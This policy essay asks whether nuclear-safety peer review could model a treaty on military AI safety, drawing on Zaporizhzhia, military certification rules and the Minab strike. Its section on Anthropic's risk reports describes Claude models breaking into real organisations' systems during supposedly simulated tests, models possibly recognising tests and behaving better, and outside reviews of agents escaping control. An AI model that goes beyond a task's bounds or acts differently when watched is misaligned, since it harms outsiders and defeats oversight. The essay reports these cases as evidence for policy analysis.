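On an optimistic reading, the review kept working through four years of war. Russia and Ukraine both filed their reports for the 2026 meeting on time, gave presentations and answered written questions. Ukraine sent 276 questions, more than three times the average for parties that asked any. Russia gave one of three presentations at a session on strengthening regulators. Neither government left the Convention, though either could have, and Russia did not use its power to block the summary.

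This is evidence that peer review can continue between enemies, and continuing it had some practical value. Ukraine has other nuclear plants, and Russia has a large fleet, including old reactors that worry its neighbours. If the meeting had collapsed, other governments would have lost a regular chance to question both countries about these plants.

Attendance is weaker evidence of a shared interest in avoiding accidents, because each side had another reason to come. If Korikov was right, Russia wanted other governments to get used to treating the plant as Russian, and Ukraine needed to be there to prevent that. Both might have attended even if neither had any interest in the other's safety advice.

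A pessimist would say the review survived by setting aside the plant that most needed it. Zaporizhzhia's reactors are shut down, which reduces the danger, but their fuel still needs cooling by electric pumps. According to the UK government's *Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine* (2026), the plant had lost all outside power twelve times between the start of the war and March 2026. UNN reported the nineteenth loss in June. The Insider's *Russia asks IAEA to escort fuel convoy to Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026) reports that the plant was again running on backup generators at the end of August.

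Delegates did discuss the plant in the closed sessions of 2023 and argued about it again in 2026, which qualifies the pessimist's view. But the parties produced no agreed assessment of the plant's condition and no public recommendation on how to make it safer, so the pessimist is right about Zaporizhzhia. Although the optimist is right about most other reactors, the failure at Zaporizhzhia matters more for a treaty meant to prevent accidents, because the plant's reactors faced dangers that few others did.

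### What the IAEA's staff could see

The best independent information about the plant came from IAEA staff stationed there. The first team arrived on 1 September 2022, and the agency has rotated its experts ever since. One rotation ended on 18 April 2026, in the middle of the review meeting, according to Interfax's *IAEA experts' rotation at Zaporozhye NPP passes safely* (2026). Four new specialists took over in September.

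The Convention gave IAEA staff no right to be at the Zaporizhzhia plant. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) traces the agency's monitoring to resolutions by its Board of Governors. The IAEA was also responding to Ukraine's requests for assistance and had separate duties under Ukraine's safeguards agreement, which is meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. In practice, the staff also needed Russia's permission to enter. Russia wrote in a 2024 note that it had "accepted" them because the plant was near the front line, and that their main task was to prevent threats from Ukraine.

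Russia reported about fifty joint inspections by Rostekhnadzor and the IAEA between autumn 2023 and May 2024, covering control rooms, staff training, spent fuel storage and electrical equipment. It also gave IAEA staff radiation readings every day, and they took their own measurements. But Russia decided in advance what they could visit. It refused some requests for access and documents, citing martial law and the secrecy of its security arrangements, and kept the staff away from some nearby sites, saying Ukrainian forces might fire on them.

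Even with this limited access, the IAEA found problems that an occupying power would have little reason to volunteer in a national report. Euratom noted in 2023 that the IAEA had repeatedly raised concerns about military vehicles and stores in two turbine halls, where they increased the risk of fire. IAEA experts had also reported worrying levels of fatigue among the Ukrainian operating staff.

The agency's reporting was also faster and more open than the Convention's. The director general's report of June 2025 covered three months, and the Board lifted the restriction on it within two weeks. Russia and the IAEA held their thirteenth round of talks about the plant in July 2026, according to Atom Media's *Interagency consultations between Russia and the IAEA on Zaporozhskaya NPP* (2026). By then, the Convention's parties had held two regular review meetings since the seizure.

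A shared fear of an accident led to some cooperation at the Zaporizhzhia plant. In August 2026 the head of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, asked the IAEA to escort a convoy carrying fuel for the plant's generators. This also suited Russia, since an escort might have protected its trucks from attack. But the request concerned one urgent task and did not require either side to accept the other's claim to the plant.

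Zaporizhzhia is a civil plant, and the dispute in Vienna was more about who could report on it than about whether a report was true. That dispute is unlikely to recur with military AI, because two states would rarely claim the right to certify the same system. Ukraine's reporting on the plants it still controls would be a closer comparison. A frank description of their backup power would help other engineers advise on it, but it would also help Russia, which was attacking Ukraine's electricity grid. The parties did not mention in their summaries how much either country withheld for that reason.

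## What governments and developers now disclose about AI safety

No treaty requires states to tell other governments how safe their military AI is. A new agreement would have to start from what governments and companies already disclose, mostly under rules for civil AI or rules that defence ministries wrote for themselves.

### Civil AI laws and their military exemptions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires risk management, technical documentation and reports to national authorities about serious incidents for high-risk systems. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private company.

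The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force, the Act still covers the police version. The company has to document how that version performs, and a defence ministry could ask for the same documents. In a recital, the EU's legislators justified the exemption by saying that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. International law governs whom an army may attack, but it has no procedure for reporting faults in the army's software.

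The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights excludes national defence from its scope in Article 3(4). Article 3(2) also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, provided these respect international law. Like the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the treaty requires parties to report to one another. Article 24 requires each party's first report within two years of joining and further reports periodically after that, but a government can fully meet this duty without mentioning its armed forces.

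Two AI bodies that the United Nations set up in 2025 are also limited to non-military uses, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. One is a scientific panel with 40 members, and the other is a forum for governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

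These exemptions resemble the Convention's military exclusion, but civil and military uses of AI are harder to separate. A submarine's reactor is a different machine from a civil power station's, whereas an army and a bank can use the same language model. When a developer publishes the model's faults for civil customers, rivals therefore also learn something about military systems built on it, whether or not the army wants them to.

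### Declarations, summits and a decision to draft rules

The existing instrument closest to safety-only certification is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Governments that endorse it agree that they should test military AI rigorously throughout its life and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly, but it does not limit how many systems they build. They also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the declaration, but each government decides what is appropriate and when to release it, and nobody has a right to question what it releases.

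In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started another process, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The organisers held five regional consultations before the third summit, in Spain in February 2026. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina's report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes officials sharing national strategies and good practices at these consultations. Participants also worked through a fictional scenario in which they had to decide what assurances to demand before buying AI for electronic warfare, surveillance drones or decision support.

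This is the closest thing military AI has to the Convention's peer review. Officials from different countries compared how they manage the same risks, and many reported progress since the year before. But they chose what to share, and a national strategy reveals less than most of a defence ministry's documents. It can describe how an air force plans to test its drones without disclosing recent failures.

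Support for the summits has also weakened. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action in 2023. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending the third summit signed its final document, and that the United States and China did not. Afina found that many governments would rather discuss the subject at the UN.

The UN has so far mostly collected opinions. In 2024 the General Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI, and 31 replied, compared with 73 for an earlier request about autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues suggest that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons. A low response to a first, voluntary request is weak evidence that governments would ignore a duty to report, but it suggests that many would need help to write useful reports.

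In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. The United States and Russia also opposed a separate resolution on autonomous weapons, on which China abstained. The United States had voted for the previous year's version of that resolution. Bruun and colleagues attribute the change in the US vote partly to the new American administration.

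Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, in Geneva for 13 years. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. On 21 November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

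| Instrument | Does it require reports? | Who reads them? | Who has joined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | No regular report; governments promise to release "appropriate information" | Anyone, if a government publishes | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States but not China or Russia |
| REAIM summits (2023, 2024, 2026) | No; governments share policies if they wish | Other participants | Varies by summit; 35 states signed in 2026 |
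| UN resolution on military AI (December 2025) | No | – | 167 states voted in favour |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | Not settled | Not settled | Made by the parties to the conventional weapons treaty, including the United States, China and Russia |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | It would cover disclosure of risks and incidents | Not settled | No one yet |

The Geneva talks include the countries that matter most, but the text under negotiation may require states to exercise restraint. Bruun and colleagues report growing support for a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and limit the rest. In 2025, after more than a decade of talks, governments were still arguing about whether the description of these weapons should include the word "lethal". They were partly arguing about which of their own weapons the rules would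 cover. A safety-only agreement would avoid the dispute over bans, but it would still need to define the systems that states report on.

Britain proposed the last instrument in the table. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20's members include the United States, China, Russia and India, so a compact among them would reach further than the Political Declaration.

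The compact's part on incidents is the most promising for military AI, because a government finds it harder to be vague about something that has already gone wrong. But the compact is only a proposal, and if its drafters follow the EU and the Council of Europe, they will exempt defence. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), Burnham indicated that the international principles should come before a British law on AI, so Britain may ask other countries to accept disclosure before it has its own statute.

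### What armed forces certify at home

Armed forces already approve weapons before using them. Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a party that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use. The article does not require the party to disclose its conclusion.

In the United States, the main rule for AI in weapons is a Pentagon directive called *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last rewritten in January 2023. It requires realistic testing, designs that reduce the chance and consequences of a failure, and that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A drone designed to find and attack enemy radars on its own would normally need approval from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries, both before formal development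 and before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

This is a real certification process, because officials apply written criteria to a particular weapon and can refuse to approve it. But they all work for the Pentagon, which wants the weapon, much as Naval Reactors judges the reactors it develops. The directive is public, but it does not require the Pentagon to publish its approvals or the test results behind them. Congress has required the Pentagon to report to the congressional defence committees each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, so a few legislators should learn what it has certified.

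The directive also leaves out much of the AI that armies use most. It requires senior reviews for weapons that choose their own targets, but not for software that recommends targets to a human, even if the software recommends hundreds a day and the human rarely disagrees.

The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions and publishes an annual report. It is the closest thing the American military has to a separate regulatory body for this purpose. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half.

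Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive in November 2024, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, that covers AI in office software as well as weapons. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and keep evidence that a system is safe throughout its life, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Anyone can read the directive, but the assessments of individual weapons normally stay inside the ministry, so foreign governments cannot check the results.

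NATO members agreed in 2021 on six principles for responsible military AI, including reliability and the ability to switch a system off. In 2023 the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard that companies and institutions could use to check new projects against those principles. NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 added the aim of testing and evaluating AI across the alliance. The board advises on good practice and does not license members' weapons. Even so, a shared standard would give other governments some idea of what "certified" meant, which is more than either national directive offers. However, allies have far less reason to conceal a weakness from each other than from Russia.

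### The school in Minab

What a government discloses after a disaster shows its candour better than the procedures it publishes beforehand. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides a test case. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

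Press reports citing US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

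The accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a database still listed the school as a military building, the software could have processed the entry as designed, and Palantir would be right that it had not malfunctioned. A person could also have approved the strike, as Amodei's description implies, without having time to check it. At 1,000 targets a day, forces strike one about every 86 seconds, although planners may have prepared many of the targets in advance. Officials could then fairly say the military had relied too much on AI, even though the software worked as designed.

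Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether this is what happened. But no single organisation outside the Pentagon could have written an honest report on the strike. Palantir knows its software, and Anthropic knows its model but apparently not how the military used it. Only the armed forces know what the operators saw and how long they looked. In Japan, the regulator could not report faults that TEPCO hid from it. Here, the developer depends for information on the state, which is the user.

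The delay alone does not prove concealment, since a careful inquiry takes time and an early account might have helped Iran during the war. But the Pentagon moved faster after an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people. It released a long, partly censored investigation within seven months. A military can evidently explain a terrible mistake without publishing its most sensitive secrets. The Minab inquiry may be harder to publish because it concerns a system the armed forces still rely on.

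### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Some AI developers publish much more about their faults than armed forces do. In August 2026 Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its safety filters.

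Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does well on self-criticism. In a section on the limits of its argument, the company concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This admission is serious because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company credit for revealing faults it did not have to disclose, presuming that it was not leaving out the worst ones.

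Readers of the public report cannot check that presumption, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was able to look further. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the company's internal version for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They had no other special access and called their work "relatively lightweight".

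The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophic harm, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company had withheld from the public also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

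So the public version made the monitoring look better than it was, even though its conclusion was probably correct. When governments review each other's reports, a country group may likewise be right that a party's weapons are safe, but for reasons unrelated to the evidence in the report. If its judgement rests on the limits of what models can do, the group also has to reassess it each time models become more capable.

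Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, so the criticism reached the public. Outsiders cannot see whether parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety show the same restraint in their closed sessions.

The following month, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, this time with much better access, including extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in its May review of the February report. It did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic then planned changes to the text.

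In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly how much was missing. The Convention has no similar list, so a party that withholds information for national security reasons can let readers assume it had nothing to withhold.

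A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December 2026, White (2026), the head of the company's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Because METR had better access, its conclusions were better informed, but less of the evidence for them was public.

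Preparing for outside review can also improve a report. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 records of such tests. In August, while assembling records for METR, staff found some that the search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

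This supports Högberg's view that writing a report for others helps the authors find their own faults. It also shows that an honest report can be incomplete, since Anthropic did not know about the fourth incident when it disclosed the other three.

The same company could be less frank with a different audience. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint from the campaigner Nathan Calvin about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. Anthropic described the incidents in the letter as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", meaning the mistake that connected the tests to the internet, and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back, and according to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. A reviewer who had seen only the letter would have found the models less worrying than someone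 who had read the company's own research.

### Why states may be less candid than companies

Anthropic is an unusual company, so its reports are limited evidence about other developers, let alone defence ministries. Amodei describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which it aims to raise the industry's standards by showing that a leading company can build AI responsibly. Publishing its faults is part of that strategy. A defence ministry has no customers who might reward it for being open, and its rivals are unlikely to follow its example.

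Early in 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot in which METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would escape their control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Four competitors therefore accepted the same outside assessor, and operators of nuclear plants do something similar through WANO. But unlike rival militaries, the AI companies were not preparing to fight one another, and each could withdraw without raising suspicions of an attack.

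How a rival could use the information matters more. Anthropic mainly redacted evidence that might help competitors build better AI. It disclosed many faults in its safeguards, because a competitor gains little from knowing that a filter failed for eleven months, especially after the company has repaired it. An air force would have the same reasons to hide what its AI can do, and it would also have a reason to hide what the AI does badly, as with the anti-radar drone.

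Companies also answer to people who can punish them. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and investors can sue a company that misleads them. A legislature can require disclosure by law. Neither lawsuits nor disclosure laws work well against a state that reports to other states. Within a state, a defence ministry can resist its own overseers, as the safety board for American weapons plants has found.

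A company's report also covers a different subject. Anthropic's risk report deals with dangers such as misaligned models and help with biological weapons. Even an honest account of these dangers would not show whether an army strikes the wrong building, because the army chooses the data, the targets and how long a person has to check them.

One British case suggests that government bodies can be candid about AI. On 4 August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a report on an incident in its own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the incident in detail. The institute had asked a Claude model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.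 The institute has since changed that practice.

The admission was embarrassing, since the institute exists to make AI safer, but it was relatively easy to make. People had been affected and might have complained, the model belonged to a private company, and no enemy could use the mistake in a war. An army with a faulty targeting system would have only the first of these reasons to publish, and the people affected might be citizens of an enemy country.

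## What a military AI version would have to contain

A treaty on the safety of military AI would need a list of duties, rules on secrecy and a standard for reviewers to apply. The Convention on Nuclear Safety offers a starting point for the list of duties. Researchers have applied many ideas from nuclear history to AI, but almost none from this treaty.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

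*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. They cover the early years of the atomic bomb, strategy between rivals, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Works on institutions often discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most also stress the limits of the idea, because software is harder to track than uranium and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is.

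Hatz's review does not mention the Convention. It excluded works that proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as weapons, but a proposal for a new treaty modelled on the Convention would still have qualified.

Hatz argues that even a nuclear policy that would fail for AI is useful to study, because the reasons it would fail show what an AI policy needs. This is a reply to the common criticism that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare, and it is a good reason to try applying the Convention to military AI even if the fit is poor.

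Two works come closer to the Convention. *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) draws on the IAEA's nuclear safety work rather than its better-known inspections for weapons material. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), written mostly by Chinese experts, cites the Convention and its peer reviews in a footnote. It recommends the IAEA as a model that balances enforcement with collaboration, but the Convention could contribute only the collaboration.

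Researchers have proposed something like certification for civil AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) mentions proposals for an international institution that would certify national regulators. One is the International AI Organisation suggested by Trager and colleagues. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares it with the international bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime.

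For military AI, researchers more often suggest confidence-building measures. The American think tank CNAS (2021) defines these as steps that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent accidental conflict. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) think it may be too early for arms control and point to these measures as another option. Like safety-only certification, they rely on openness and do not limit weapons. But nobody seems to have proposed the Convention as a model for military AI, so a military version has to be worked out from the treaty's articles.

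### Translating the Convention's duties

Article 8 requires a regulatory body that is separate from the promoters of nuclear power. The military equivalent would be a testing authority that does not take orders from the service that wants the weapon. Full separation is unlikely, since both would normally answer to the same defence minister. But a ministry could tell any foreign government how many people the authority employs, who can overrule it and how often it has refused a certificate. The United States could also report how often its deputy secretary of defence has waived the senior reviews of autonomous weapons. Disclosing these facts might embarrass a ministry but would not help an enemy defeat a weapon.

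Under Article 9, the licence holder has prime responsibility for a plant's safety. Responsibility for military AI is harder to assign because, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. The armed service is the best choice for this role, because it decides what data the system uses, where it operates and how long a person has to check its output. Its contracts could oblige the developer to hand over test records and report faults. A state could publish these rules safely, but it might not want to name the developer, because a rival could then look for weaknesses in the company's civil products.

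Article 14's duty to assess safety before use would be the hardest to adapt. A ministry could report that it tests drones under jamming, since any competent air force does. It could not report which kinds of jamming it used or how often the drone failed without revealing something about the weapon to a rival.

Even the method of a test can be sensitive. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that a test of whether an AI system can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train the system to help with them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) similarly judges that rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols than on testing. Protocols mostly contain what all sides already know. Foreign reviewers could therefore ask who ran the tests, whether anyone independent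 repeated them and whether engineers retest the system after an update, but they would rarely see the results.

Article 19 requires operators to report significant incidents to the regulatory body, and parties to share the important lessons. The parties to a military treaty would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Bucknall and colleagues see a common definition as a promising subject for cooperation, although they are mainly concerned with civil AI. RAND also considers incident reporting one of the safer subjects for the United States to discuss with China. By early 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it.

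Military incidents would need two reporting procedures, one for urgent warnings and one for lessons that can wait. A country whose drone crossed a border out of control would have to tell its neighbour at once. If a drone misread a radar during an exercise, its owner could share the lesson after engineers had repaired the fault. Yearly incident totals would be safe to publish but hard to interpret, because an air force that records every near miss will look worse than one that ignores them.

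Emergency plans, the subject of Article 16, are the easiest to share, because a plan to warn a neighbour works only if the neighbour knows about it. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* lists nuclear precedents that governments could adapt for AI, including crisis hotlines, contacts between armed forces, and advance notice of missile launches and major exercises.

The plan should also say what records the two sides would exchange after an incident, because a government could attack a radar station on purpose, then call the hotline and blame its software. Some details would have to stay secret, such as which signal makes a drone turn back, because an enemy could use them.

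### A national report on a fictional drone

The table shows what a short national report on an anti-radar drone might contain and who could read each line. The drone, the country and all the figures are fictional.

| Line in the report | Who could read it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The testing authority answers to the deputy defence minister, and the air force cannot overrule it. | Rivals | It describes an office and not the drone. |
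| 2. Last year the authority refused two certificates, and the minister waived testing for one other system. | Rivals | It is embarrassing but of little use in a war. |
| 3. The air force is responsible for the drone's safety and must investigate every mistaken identification. | Rivals | It gives away nothing about performance. |
| 4. Testers flew the drone against military and civilian radars, with and without jamming. | Rivals | They would assume this anyway. |
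| 5. Engineers have changed the software four times since certification, and the authority retested it after two of the changes. | Rivals | It reveals a weak procedure but no particular fault. |
| 6. Without jamming, the drone chose the wrong radar in 3 of 400 test flights. | Allies only | It shows how well the drone works. |
| 7. Under one type of jamming, it chose the wrong radar in 41 of 200 test flights, and no repair is ready. | Nobody | It would tell an enemy how to defeat the drone. |
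| 8. During an exercise in March, a drone locked on to an airport's weather radar, and the operator called off the attack. | Allies at once, rivals after a repair | The fault is useful to an enemy only while it lasts. |
| 9. Operators can cancel an attack by satellite link until 15 seconds before impact. | Nobody | An enemy could try to block the link. |
| 10. If a drone loses contact near a border, the air force will warn the neighbouring country by hotline. | Rivals | The warning works only if the neighbour expects it. |

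Rivals could read six of the ten lines immediately and a seventh later, and would learn a fair amount about how the country certifies weapons. Line 5 is especially useful because a foreign delegate could ask why two updates went untested, and ask again at the next meeting.

But rivals would not learn that the drone picks the wrong target in about one flight in five under a certain kind of jamming. Everything in the report would be true, but it would still fail the test of honest reporting because it would omit the most serious fault the government knew about. Even allies would not be told of the fault, although an ally with radars near the fighting would have good reason to want to know.

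The government could add that it had withheld two facts for national security reasons, much as METR, after reviewing Anthropic, listed the evidence it could not discuss. That would be more honest, but it might prompt a rival to look for the fault. If every government routinely added such a line, rivals could no longer take it as a hint, but reviewers would also learn very little from it.

Line 6 could cause a different problem. An error rate below 1 percent is impressive, so the government might decide to publish it after all to deter its enemies. If governments can choose which results to release, reviewers will see mostly good ones.

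### Three ways round the military exclusion

Governments kept military facilities out of the Convention, and they would probably resist a full report on their military AI too. A treaty could require less disclosure in three ways.

| Design | Who reads the reports | What readers could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and procedures only | All parties | How a state tests and approves its systems | Nothing about whether a particular system works |
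| Voluntary declaration of chosen systems | All parties | Some results and faults for those systems | States can leave out the systems that worry others most |
| Confidential review among allies | Allies | Test results and known faults | Rivals get little reassurance |

Under the first design, each state would file something like lines 1 to 5 and line 10 for its armed forces as a whole. Reviewers could visit as well as read the reports. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), auditors can assess an organisation's procedures for managing risk and responding to emergencies, and its safety culture, as the IAEA does when it visits nuclear sites. A visiting team could interview the staff of a testing authority without going near a weapon.

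Japan's experience shows how little a review visit may achieve. The IAEA team that visited its regulator before the Fukushima accident found it "effectively independent". But the team also noticed that the regulator moved its staff too often, and a similar team might notice that a military AI testing authority had too few engineers or that generals ignored its advice.

The second design would let a state decide which systems to report on in detail. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under one of these, states volunteer information beyond what they have to report. Krawec considers a version for AI companies moderately feasible, because they already publish some safety information.

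Volunteered information is useful to the IAEA because the agency compares it with compulsory declarations, its own inspections and public sources. Under a military AI treaty, only public sources would be available for comparison. States might also volunteer nothing, as seems to have happened with the military opt-in clause in the Joint Convention, or declare only harmless systems, such as software that orders spare parts.

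Armed forces keep most things secret, including equipment that works perfectly, so a rival could not conclude much from a missing declaration. States would therefore have less reason to declare more just to avoid the suspicion that they are hiding a fault.

Voluntary declarations would be most useful for systems whose failure could start a war that nobody wants, such as early-warning software. Bucknall and colleagues describe a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Both sides gained from preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

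Hatz cites research by Ding, who found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust. AI is far more complicated, so a state might explain how its officers double-check an alarm but keep the software that raises it secret. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed on one principle about people's role, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

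Under the third design, reviewers could examine real test results. The British and American AI safety institutes have already tested models together, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Allies also often buy equipment from the same companies, so a fault in one country's drone may be present in another's. But the allies might judge a weapon too leniently if they had bought it or hoped to sell it, and each additional reader of the results would increase the risk of a leak.

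States could combine the first and third designs by reporting their procedures to everyone and their results to allies. The allies could then publish how many systems they had reviewed and how many of their recommendations were still open. This would show rivals that a state other than the weapon's owner had seen the evidence. The reassurance would be limited, since Russia, for example, is unlikely to trust a British review of an American drone's safety.

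### Why reactors are easier to review

Other countries can measure radioactive fallout from a serious reactor accident, so a government cannot hide the accident for long. An AI failure may leave no such trace. If a system mistakes a bus for a missile launcher and an analyst notices and cancels the strike, nobody outside the building will know. When an attack goes wrong, the damage may be obvious but not the cause. The public knows that a bomb hit the school in Minab, but not what part AI played.

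Other countries also have more reason to want a reactor to be safe than a weapon. The United States helped China with reactor safety in the belief that "a nuclear accident anywhere is a nuclear accident everywhere", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The cooperation also gave American companies access to the Chinese market. But a country often gains when a rival's weapons fail, which is why the government in the earlier disclosure model kept quiet about its drone.

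Making a weapon safer can increase the danger to others, which is much less of a concern with a power station. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage a driver to go faster. American officials decided not to share permissive action links with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would then keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. Hatz describes a similar result from a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, in which safety investments can raise the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

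Military AI also has no equivalent to the IAEA's nuclear standards, which, according to the online overview *AI relevant regulation IAEA*, many governments choose to follow. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) found no governance framework devoted solely to AI in nuclear forces, where the stakes are highest.

After more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, governments have agreed on some core principles. SIPRI reports that these include that international humanitarian law applies and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. An engineer cannot turn either principle directly into a pass-fail test for a drone. For instance, neither specifies an acceptable rate of mistaken identifications.

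Governments could write more precise standards, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies often use standard-setting to promote their own interests. For example, a country whose drones identify targets well but easily lose contact with their operators would want strict rules on identification and loose ones on communications.

Military AI also changes faster than reactors do. A reactor may run for 50 years with its basic design unchanged, so a report written every three years stays reasonably accurate. An army could replace its targeting model several times in the seven months between filing a report and meeting in Vienna, and delegates would be discussing software the army no longer used. They could still usefully review the rules for approving updates, which change more slowly.

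Fujimoto and Benz think the lack of anything physical to measure is a more basic problem. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI system will behave safely. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think the researchers' methods yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

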